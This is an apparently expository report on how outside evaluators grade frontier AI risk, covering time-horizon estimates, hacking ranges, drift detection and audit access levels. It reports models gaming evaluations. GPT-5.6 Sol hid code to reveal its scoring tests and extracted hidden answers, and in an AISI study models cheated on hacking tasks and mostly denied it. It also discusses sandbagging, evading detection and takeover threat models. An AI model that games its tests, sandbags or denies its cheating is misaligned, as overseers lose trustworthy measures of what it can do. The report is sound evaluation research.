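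METR reported on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). AISI published two reports on hacking, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026 and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December 2026. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the month it was released. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes METR's study of the pace of research inside Anthropic.

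| Evaluator and subject | Access | Time or budget | Form of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Reasoning traces and written assurances from OpenAI | Two weeks | A number with an interval, and a judgement of low risk |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning traces, a "railfree" version and answers to a questionnaire | Not stated | Three numbers, none of them robust; a threshold judged not met |
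| AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | A model not on general release | Ten attempts at a simulated attack, up to 100 million tokens each | A minimum: "at least capable" |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber safeguards switched off | Median successful runs of 43 and 15 hours | A minimum |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | Open weights | Less than four weeks after release | A rank among Chinese models |
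| METR on research at Anthropic, in The Indian Express | Internal data and interviews | 11 weeks | A number with an interval |

The only estimates with both a lower and an upper limit come from METR, which had reasoning traces or internal data in each case.

### How METR argued for low risk

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR has models attempt software tasks that people have already timed, then fits a curve to each model's results:

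P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half.

METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. On a scale with boundaries at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, that interval overlaps three grades. But METR wanted to answer a broader question: whether anything OpenAI might build in the next six months could be dangerous, either by making AI researchers more than ten times as fast or by acquiring resources, running independently of people and evading shutdown.

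METR estimated a range of horizon growth rates from OpenAI's past models and projected them forward from the new result. It started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally. In a pessimistic case, the 97.5th percentile, the horizon reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR then allowed for a horizon of up to 20 hours and judged that even such a model would probably be too unreliable to pose either danger. It concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over those six months was "very low", provided that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend.

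The argument also depends on how test results relate to real work. METR had found that AI agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tests, so it treated the test results as a rough upper limit. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* later used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can handle.

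A low grade of this kind can tolerate a fair amount of measurement error because the margin is wide, but the margin may be narrower than it looks, since a few scoring decisions can use it up. When METR recalculated the horizon after dropping seven faulty tasks and counting all successful cheating as legitimate, it got 5 hours 15 minutes, which it considered far from concerning. If the April forecast rose in the same proportion, it would reach about 26 hours, more than the 20 that METR had allowed for. This does not overturn METR's conclusion, because METR did not describe 20 hours as the point where danger begins.

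### What OpenAI's written answers added

METR's argument depends on the model having shown roughly what it could do, and the model's failures alone cannot establish that. So when METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

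METR redacted the checklist's exact wording, as its staff member Sato confirmed, but three months later it published a summary of the answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any internal tool or technique known to improve performance drastically. It also said it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces. According to OpenAI, the results matched what it expected from the amount of computing power used in training, and it knew of no evidence directly contradicting them.

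These facts concern the training and OpenAI's internal results, so an evaluator could not establish them by sending more prompts. They did not change the estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, but they gave METR a reason to read it as an approximate value instead of a lower bound, which could not support a low grade.

METR assumed the statements were true and did not verify them. An honest developer can also be wrong, since "no known evidence" covers only what its staff have noticed. METR's own search for sandbagging covered only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. It found none in which the model considered underperforming, but only 31 of them came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that counted towards the horizon. In earlier work, METR's monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it did equally well here, and the 31 transcripts were independent, the model could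 still have been sandbagging in up to 12% of such runs. METR called its evidence on this point weak.

On 12 November, eight days into the evaluation, OpenAI also told METR that a bug might have affected the model under test and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its final results after that. Customers would not normally get such a warning, so an evaluator with only an API key might have published a grade for the faulty version.

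This extra access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

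### One model, three time horizons

By June 2026, METR had expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). The larger suite still didn't work on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks, the model hid code in intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

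METR tried three ways of scoring these attempts. The last column shows where each estimate would fall on a scale whose boundaries double from 1 to 256 hours.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 to 16 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64 to 128 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Above 256 hours |

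Changing the scoring rule moves the same model up five grades. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since the first interval overlaps four grades and the second six. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the last is far beyond the range in which it trusts the test.

A coarser scale helps only partly. With boundaries at 1, 10 and 100 hours, the first two estimates share a grade and the third falls in the next one up. But the interval around the lowest estimate, 5 to 40 hours, still crosses the 10-hour boundary.

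The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. More attempts at those tasks would help only if the model stopped cheating on them. The gap between the other two estimates is harder to remove because they measure different things. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon measures what the model achieved within the rules, which can understate its ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because a model that finds the answer to a programming task may not be able to write the program.

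Seven months earlier, the choice of how to score cheating had made little difference. METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and people confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those runs as successes raised the time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, which left the model in the same grade on the doubling scale. An evaluator can't assume that a scoring rule with a small effect on one model will have a small effect on the next. METR also believes that how much a model cheats depends partly on the wording of the prompts and instructions, so two careful evaluators might find different rates of cheating in the same model.

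Rankings have the same problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting its cheating as success raises its estimate more than twentyfold, but a fair ranking would then need the same rule for the Claude models, which may well have cheated too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked, so asking a model is a poor substitute for reading what it did.

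Even without cheating, the doubling scale would have unequal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Boundaries at 4, 8 and 16 minutes would separate models of nearly equal ability. For longer tasks, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so this objection matters less for the newest models.

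METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It could not repeat its argument from November, because two of the three estimates and the upper end of the strictest interval exceeded 20 hours. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The trend is weak evidence about a model that might have departed from it, so the conclusion rests mostly on OpenAI's scores. METR could still place the model below one broad threshold after the measurement failed, but only because it had this other evidence.

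The model cheated openly, which gave METR some reassurance about its alignment because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It says that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. An evaluator who sees only outputs would probably give the better-behaved model a better grade.

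### Hacking tests and minimum levels

AISI usually words its conclusions as minimums. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on isolated hacking tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to break into. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

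AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given network access. It could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also did not treat the model's failures as evidence of a limit on its abilities. The model could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems along the way. Its performance was also still improving when it reached its budget of 100 million tokens. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts a month later.

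The newer version also solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the older version. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65% for the older version and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. These intervals overlap too much for The Last Ones alone to show that the model had improved. Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had solved it before.

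Small gaps on the isolated tasks are just as hard to interpret. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI's earlier figure of 73% for Mythos Preview would reverse that order, although the two sets of tasks may differ. The full suite has 95 tasks in four tiers. If the tiers are the same size, each has about 24 tasks, and a score near 70% has a standard error of up to nine percentage points. These results support only moderate confidence that both models are well ahead of GPT-5.4, which scored 52.4%, and they can't show which of the two is better.

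The result was much clearer on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, a hardened network that AISI spent five months building without planting a route into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and the lower bound of the 95% interval for its true success rate is 74%. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

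The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that readers should treat the findings "as a floor, not a ceiling". Even that floor needs careful description, because a mistake in the cyber range's router let the models reach protected services from a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other limits, including the absence of human defenders and a security feature that AISI had turned off for technical reasons. The result supports the claim that the models can break into a network like this one, but leaves open how they would do against a well-run security team.

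Success on the range also no longer separates the two strongest models, because both always succeed, but they still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An evaluator could use such figures to distinguish between models that pass every test, although cost depends on the provider's prices as well as the model's skill.

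AISI got these results with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI says that AISI also switched off the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol in an earlier exercise to measure its underlying ability. A customer who sent the same tasks to the public service might see mostly refusals. Those refusals would be useful evidence about the service but would not show the minimum level of ability that AISI found.

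### Comparisons and access inside a company

CAISI often reports how a model compares with others. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, and that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US ones in performance, cost and security. Like other relative grades, these comparisons don't show whether any of the models is dangerous.

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the gap between models in months. How large a difference in capability eight months represents depends on the pace of progress. A model eight months behind has a quarter of the leader's time horizon if the horizons of leading models double every four months, and almost half if they double every seven. CAISI did not measure the lag in time horizons, but the same problem arises with any measure that improves at a varying pace.

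METR's study of Anthropic shows that an estimate can remain uncertain even with deep access. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed staff and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval is far narrower than any of those for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its upper limit is still almost twice its lower limit.

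Someone with access only to released models might have missed the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, the case for faster progress depends heavily on Anthropic's unreleased models. The released ones fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The outputs of deployed models can therefore be outdated evidence of how quickly a company is approaching a dangerous capability.

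Readers can't fully check METR's result, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster. An evaluation based on outputs supports a weaker claim but is easier to repeat, since anyone with an API key can run it.

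For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than tests of one model at its public release.

### The developers' own levels

Developers have full access to their models, yet their scales are also coarse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks, which makes three grades including "below High". A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open up new routes. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2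 covers models that could help more expert groups make novel weapons capable of far more damage.

Even these few boundaries have been hard to apply. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company could rule out the higher level, so each acted as if its model had reached it.

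A simple calculation explains this choice. Let p be the chance that a model is above the boundary, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards and L the loss from leaving out necessary ones. The developer should choose the higher level when

p > C / L.

If the loss from omitting precautions would be 20 times the burden of taking them, a 5% chance that the model is above the boundary is enough to justify a High rating. A precautionary High therefore doesn't mean that the model is probably above the boundary. An outside evaluator who treats that rating as a measurement and checks a finer scale against it will overestimate how well the developer knows the model's ability.

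In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model was "very low". METR, which also had access to non-public material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this grade. The risk may still have been very low.

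Outside evaluators may be able to use more grades than developers do. Developers' levels trigger decisions, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release, and a company with three sets of safeguards has little use for seven grades. Developers also publish finer results alongside their levels, including percentage scores on individual tests. Thin evidence explains why they assign some levels as a precaution, but not why they have so few levels.

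An outside evaluator can justify a finer scale if each grade states only a minimum. AISI's tests suggest six such levels for hacking: its four tiers of isolated tasks, a weakly defended network and a hardened one. Mythos Preview would be at least at the fifth level and GPT-6.2 Astra at least at the sixth. The order is not strict, because a model may solve a harder test and fail an easier one of a different kind. METR's latest tests show similar unevenness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined abilities relevant to AI research, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models that do well at coding still designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful. Separate minimums for coding, hacking and research judgement would therefore be easier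 to defend than one overall level.

None of these minimums has a corresponding upper bound. METR argued for an upper bound on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, relying on reasoning traces, a wide margin and unverified assurances from OpenAI, and the argument supported only a grade of "low".

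## Whether the service tested is the service in use

An evaluator with a customer's key rarely gets a warning like the one OpenAI gave METR about a possible bug. The evaluator sends prompts to a named service, and the provider decides what runs under that name.

### What lies behind a model's name

A model's name can refer to one fixed version or to whichever version the provider currently prefers. A grade can also change while the weights stay the same, because the provider may add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), filters on requests and replies, or tools such as web search, and it sets limits for each account. The grade can also change with the temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are, and the reasoning setting, which controls how long the model works before it answers.

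*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a large effect of the reasoning setting. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on medical advice that was 75% subtly harmful, then asked it whether it would take resources or access it didn't need. With reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off in both copies, the gap was 30.4 points. Turning reasoning off also lowers Qwen's usual share of acceptable answers from about 95% to about 85%, so the harmful model's share drops from about 95% to roughly 55%. On a scale with boundaries ten points apart, an operator who turned off reasoning to save money would move this model by about four grades.

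Temperature also affects test results. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the average rate at which small models switched between refusing and complying on repeat runs rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Switches in opposite directions partly cancel out in a violation rate, so temperature probably affects a grade less than it affects the switching rate.

The way an evaluator accesses a model can matter as much as the model's settings. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that one model refused, in all fifteen runs on one interface, to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. The same version always gave the claim a score of 25 through the API.

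*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chatbot systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the matching APIs, using identical prompts. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the APIs. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the API gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, so a scale fine enough to separate those two versions would be too fine to carry over from the API to the app. Changing the system prompt, sampling and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap. The study could match apps to APIs only approximately, because providers rarely reveal exactly which version an app runs.

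An evaluator can't correct for differences between the API and the chat app with a fixed adjustment, because their direction varies between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app.

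### How filters and limits hide the ceiling

When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, the service answers with Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Permission Denied* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this happened in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. If the service passes 70% of trials, an evaluator who doesn't know how Fable 5 would have done on the flagged ones can say only that Fable 5's own score lies between 49.1% and 90.9%. Even a grade that states only a minimum level of capability could be too high, because Opus may have produced some of the successes. *Permission Denied* recorded which model served every request, and evaluators who can get this information should publish it with the grade.

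A filter can also make a capable model look weak if the evaluator counts blocked attempts as failures. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts provider blocks separately from model refusals and leaves both out of the pass rate, which therefore covers only the attempts that got through. Those may not include the most dangerous tasks. For refusal grades, the filter is part of what the evaluator measures. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports a 94.5-point spread in refusal rates on identical biology prompts, concentrated at Anthropic's API, and attributes the spread more to the access path than to the weights. A reassuring grade based on those refusals would apply to the service, not to the same weights used outside it.

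Rate limits restrict both the size of a test and the length of each attempt. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries in any three-hour period to stay within providers' limits. At that pace, a test with 12,000 prompts takes ten days, and the service may change during that time. Rate limits affect long tasks more. In AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, so it would have looked less capable if the account's limit had stopped it earlier.

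### Drift and what it measures

Concern that a model can change while keeping its name goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. In a test of whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

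Critics objected that a change in the model's habits could register on this measure as a loss of ability. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost all of them composite. Calling every number composite scores about 50% on this set but would score about 90% on a set with one prime in ten. The June version had also stopped writing out its working, although the prompt asked for it. The coding test had a similar weakness. It counted only code that ran exactly as the model returned it, so a change in formatting could look like worse programming.

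The criticism undermines the claim that GPT-4 became worse at mathematics, but not the claim that its behaviour changed. A violation-rate grade depends on behaviour, so the study is still a good reason to name the version in a grade. Customers could still choose either version through the API, however, and the study doesn't show that a fixed version changes after release.

The retest by Kirgis and colleagues is closer to an outside evaluator's problem. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, which the provider can point to a newer version. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. The size of the change is uncertain because there were only 14 scenarios and the graders agreed moderately, but a grade from the first test would have been a poor predictor of the second test's results.

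### Testing whether two services match

An evaluator can check for a change by comparing replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from two services, A and B, and count the positions at which two replies have the same token, or piece of text. If k(A, B) is the average count for one reply from each service, the difference between the services is

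D = k(A, A) + k(B, B) − 2k(A, B).

Suppose two replies from the same service match at 12 of 50 positions on average, while replies from different services match at 11. Then D is 2. To test whether chance could explain this, the evaluator shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time.

Gao and colleagues tested for models altered by watermarking or by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts, ten replies to each and a false-alarm rate set at 5%, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker against the mildest loss of precision, and a version that compared characters instead of tokens missed about a quarter of swaps between similar Llama models. They applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and it flagged 11 as different from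 the weights Meta had released.

A flagged difference doesn't show that the service is more dangerous. On a coding task, the size of the statistical difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. The method also needs a trusted reference. Evaluators can run an open-weight model themselves, but for a closed model they may have only earlier replies from the same service. They can use those replies to detect a change, but not to confirm that the original model was the advertised one.

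Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested harder cases. Trained classifiers told quantised models from the originals with close to 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. On smaller models, the test by Gao and colleagues detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. On larger models, when a quantised version supplied only 20% of the replies, the test's detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably for every service against a determined provider. Special hardware can certify which model is running, but only if the provider agrees to use it. In their test, it reduced throughput on a busy server by under 3%.

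Undetected substitution of a quantised model may hardly affect a grade, since the quantised model's benchmark scores were usually close to the original's. A less similar substitute could matter more. If the advertised model breaks the standard in 0.5% of replies and a substitute does so in 5%, a service that uses the substitute for one request in five has a violation rate of 1.4%. With grade boundaries at 0.3%, 1% and 3%, the service belongs one risk grade higher than the advertised model. An evaluator who tests the service would grade it correctly but publish the grade under the wrong model's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about companies that resell access to well-known models. It also notes that a mismatch with the official service does not by itself identify the cause.

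*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes frequent checks more practical. Its method sends 800 short requests at each check and adds up the evidence of change over time. In tests on models the team hosted itself, the method detected four of five kinds of change at the next check, including quantisation and a new model version, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Among commercial services offering the same Kimi model, the developer's own service was stable throughout, while nearly every check of another provider's service signalled a change.

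*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only 15 requests to check whether a model has changed. It uses prompts on which two possible first words are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. On altered copies of nine open-weight models, the method had an AUROC of 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing. Finding the prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services, but the search found none on about a fifth of them.

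These prompts are mostly meaningless fragments, so a provider could add or remove a filter that acts only on harmful requests without changing the replies to the fragments. An evaluator should therefore also repeat some of the prompts the grade was based on.

### When the provider can recognise the evaluator

A provider that can recognize an evaluator's requests could answer them with a more cautious system. It could also change the system after the test. Researchers have studied this mainly in fairness audits of programs that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a version in which the auditor compares the approval rates for two groups, and the provider passes if the gap is small enough.

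*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single channel cannot detect any manipulation that meets the threshold. In the proof, the provider knows the queries and what the auditor will calculate. If no set of answers can pass, the audit could never certify anyone. Otherwise, the provider can give passing answers that are consistent with one another, as an honest provider would.

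This argument does not depend on fairness, so it also applies to a violation rate. If a provider gives the evaluator 1,000 acceptable replies, those replies support the same grade whether or not other customers get the same system.

*Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites an earlier proof that no way of choosing queries beats random sampling when the range of models a provider might use is wide enough. Knowing what kind of model the provider uses narrows that range, and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) notes that an auditor who knows this may need fewer queries to guard against a later switch.

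Other defences use information that the provider doesn't control. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor checks the answers against a set of models that would be plausible for the task. According to *Fairness Auditing*, such knowledge can limit manipulation under some conditions if the auditor keeps it private, but not if it is public.

An evaluator could compare a chatbot's test replies with replies that ordinary users received to similar prompts and agreed to share. This takes as many replies from each source as it takes to tell two models apart. These proofs concern worst cases, such as a provider that recognises every test query, and are not evidence that any AI company treats evaluators differently from ordinary users.

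### What a grade should name and when it should expire

An evaluator should report each grade with the test dates, the exact model version if the provider discloses it, and whether the model was accessed through an API, an app or a reseller. The evaluator should also list the account type, system prompt, tools, and temperature and reasoning settings, or state which of these they could not see. If the provider doesn't disclose the version, the grade applies to the named service on those dates.

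The grade also needs a rule for when it expires. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 low-cost services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. If services change at a constant rate, the chance that one is still unchanged falls to 90% after about 15 days and to 50% after about 97. The sample is small, so the 15-day figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to five weeks. A fixed version of a leading commercial model may stay unchanged for longer, and many changes won't affect the grade.

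A sensible rule would set a maximum age for the grade, require regular checks, and suspend the grade when checks find a lasting change or the provider announces one. A single alarm should not be enough to suspend it, because with a 5% chance of a false alarm per check, daily checks of an unchanged service would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

The distance between grades has to allow for differences between repeat tests of the same service. If p is the violation rate, n is the number of independent replies and s is the standard deviation between repeat tests that sampling does not explain, the standard error of one test is

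√(p(1 − p)/n + s²).

If the rate is 0.5% and there is no extra variation, the 95% interval from 12,000 replies fits inside the grade from 0.3% to 1%. If the extra variation has a standard deviation (s) of 0.15 percentage points, the interval runs from about 0.18% to 0.82% and overlaps two grades. Even an unlimited number of replies from that one test would narrow the interval only to between 0.21% and 0.79%.

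In Kaplan's results, readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about three points between servers. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was 6.5 to 11 points for models that answered without reasoning. It therefore could not reliably distinguish grades five points apart for those models. Kaplan estimates that doing so would take 50 to 140 questions.

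Evaluators can estimate the standard deviation, s, by repeating the whole test on different days and from different accounts. Five repeats give only a rough estimate, because the true value could be almost three times as large.

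## Tying the grade to the access behind it

Even when a grade is published with the service, date and settings, readers don't know how much access the evaluator had. An evaluator with a customer's API key and one who spent a month with a helpful-only model might both publish "low risk". Two proposals from January 2026 would show this difference by attaching a standard label to each evaluation.

### Labels for access and labels for assurance

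Charnock and colleagues' access levels combine the depth of the evaluator's access to the model, the information the developer discloses about it, and the time allowed. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They depend on access, but also on the auditors' methods and independence and on how much of the company the audit covers.

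| Level | What the evaluator gets | Time | What the evaluator can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Reasoning traces, helpful-only versions, control over filters, the system prompt, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance, probably covering only obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities, filter responses and the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | More reliable findings on capabilities and safeguards |
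| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, details of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate of a model's upper limits |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions through an API, reasoning traces, some non-public information | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problem in the system examined |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box access, safety documents, sample logs, staff interviews | Months | Practice matches policy in the areas examined |
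| AAL-3 (high) | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any part of the company | Several years | The conclusion is very likely true, barring highly sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Also tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat |

The numbers in the two schemes don't correspond. An AAL-1 auditor sees logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. Charnock and colleagues, however, class logits as grey-box access and grant them in full only at AL3. A report that uses "level 1" therefore has to name the scheme and should preferably also list the access.

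Output access falls below both AAL-1 and AL1. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. Neither scheme therefore has a label for the most common kind of outside test, though "below AL1" would be accurate.

Even an AAL-1 audit does not support much of a grade. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, auditors report that in three weeks with API access they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They do not claim that the system falls below any risk boundary. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit at this level cannot detect capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation, or anything the company deliberately conceals. An evaluator with only a customer's API key has less to work with than these auditors and can hardly justify a stronger claim.

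A single access level can also hide differences in access to the model, information and time. Charnock and colleagues allow a developer to give deep model access with little information, or the reverse, but they don't think one kind of access can replace another. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model for five days but sees no documents has AL2 model access and less than AL1 access for information and time. Evaluators often get too little time. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is short of AL1 regardless of what else Anthropic gave them. A reader would learn more from separate entries for model, information and time than from one overall level.

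Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could already provide AL2.

### Why assurance is not a risk grade

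An assurance level describes how far readers can trust a risk grade, and it can vary independently of the grade. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. An evaluator with little access could also give a good model a good grade without being able to justify it.

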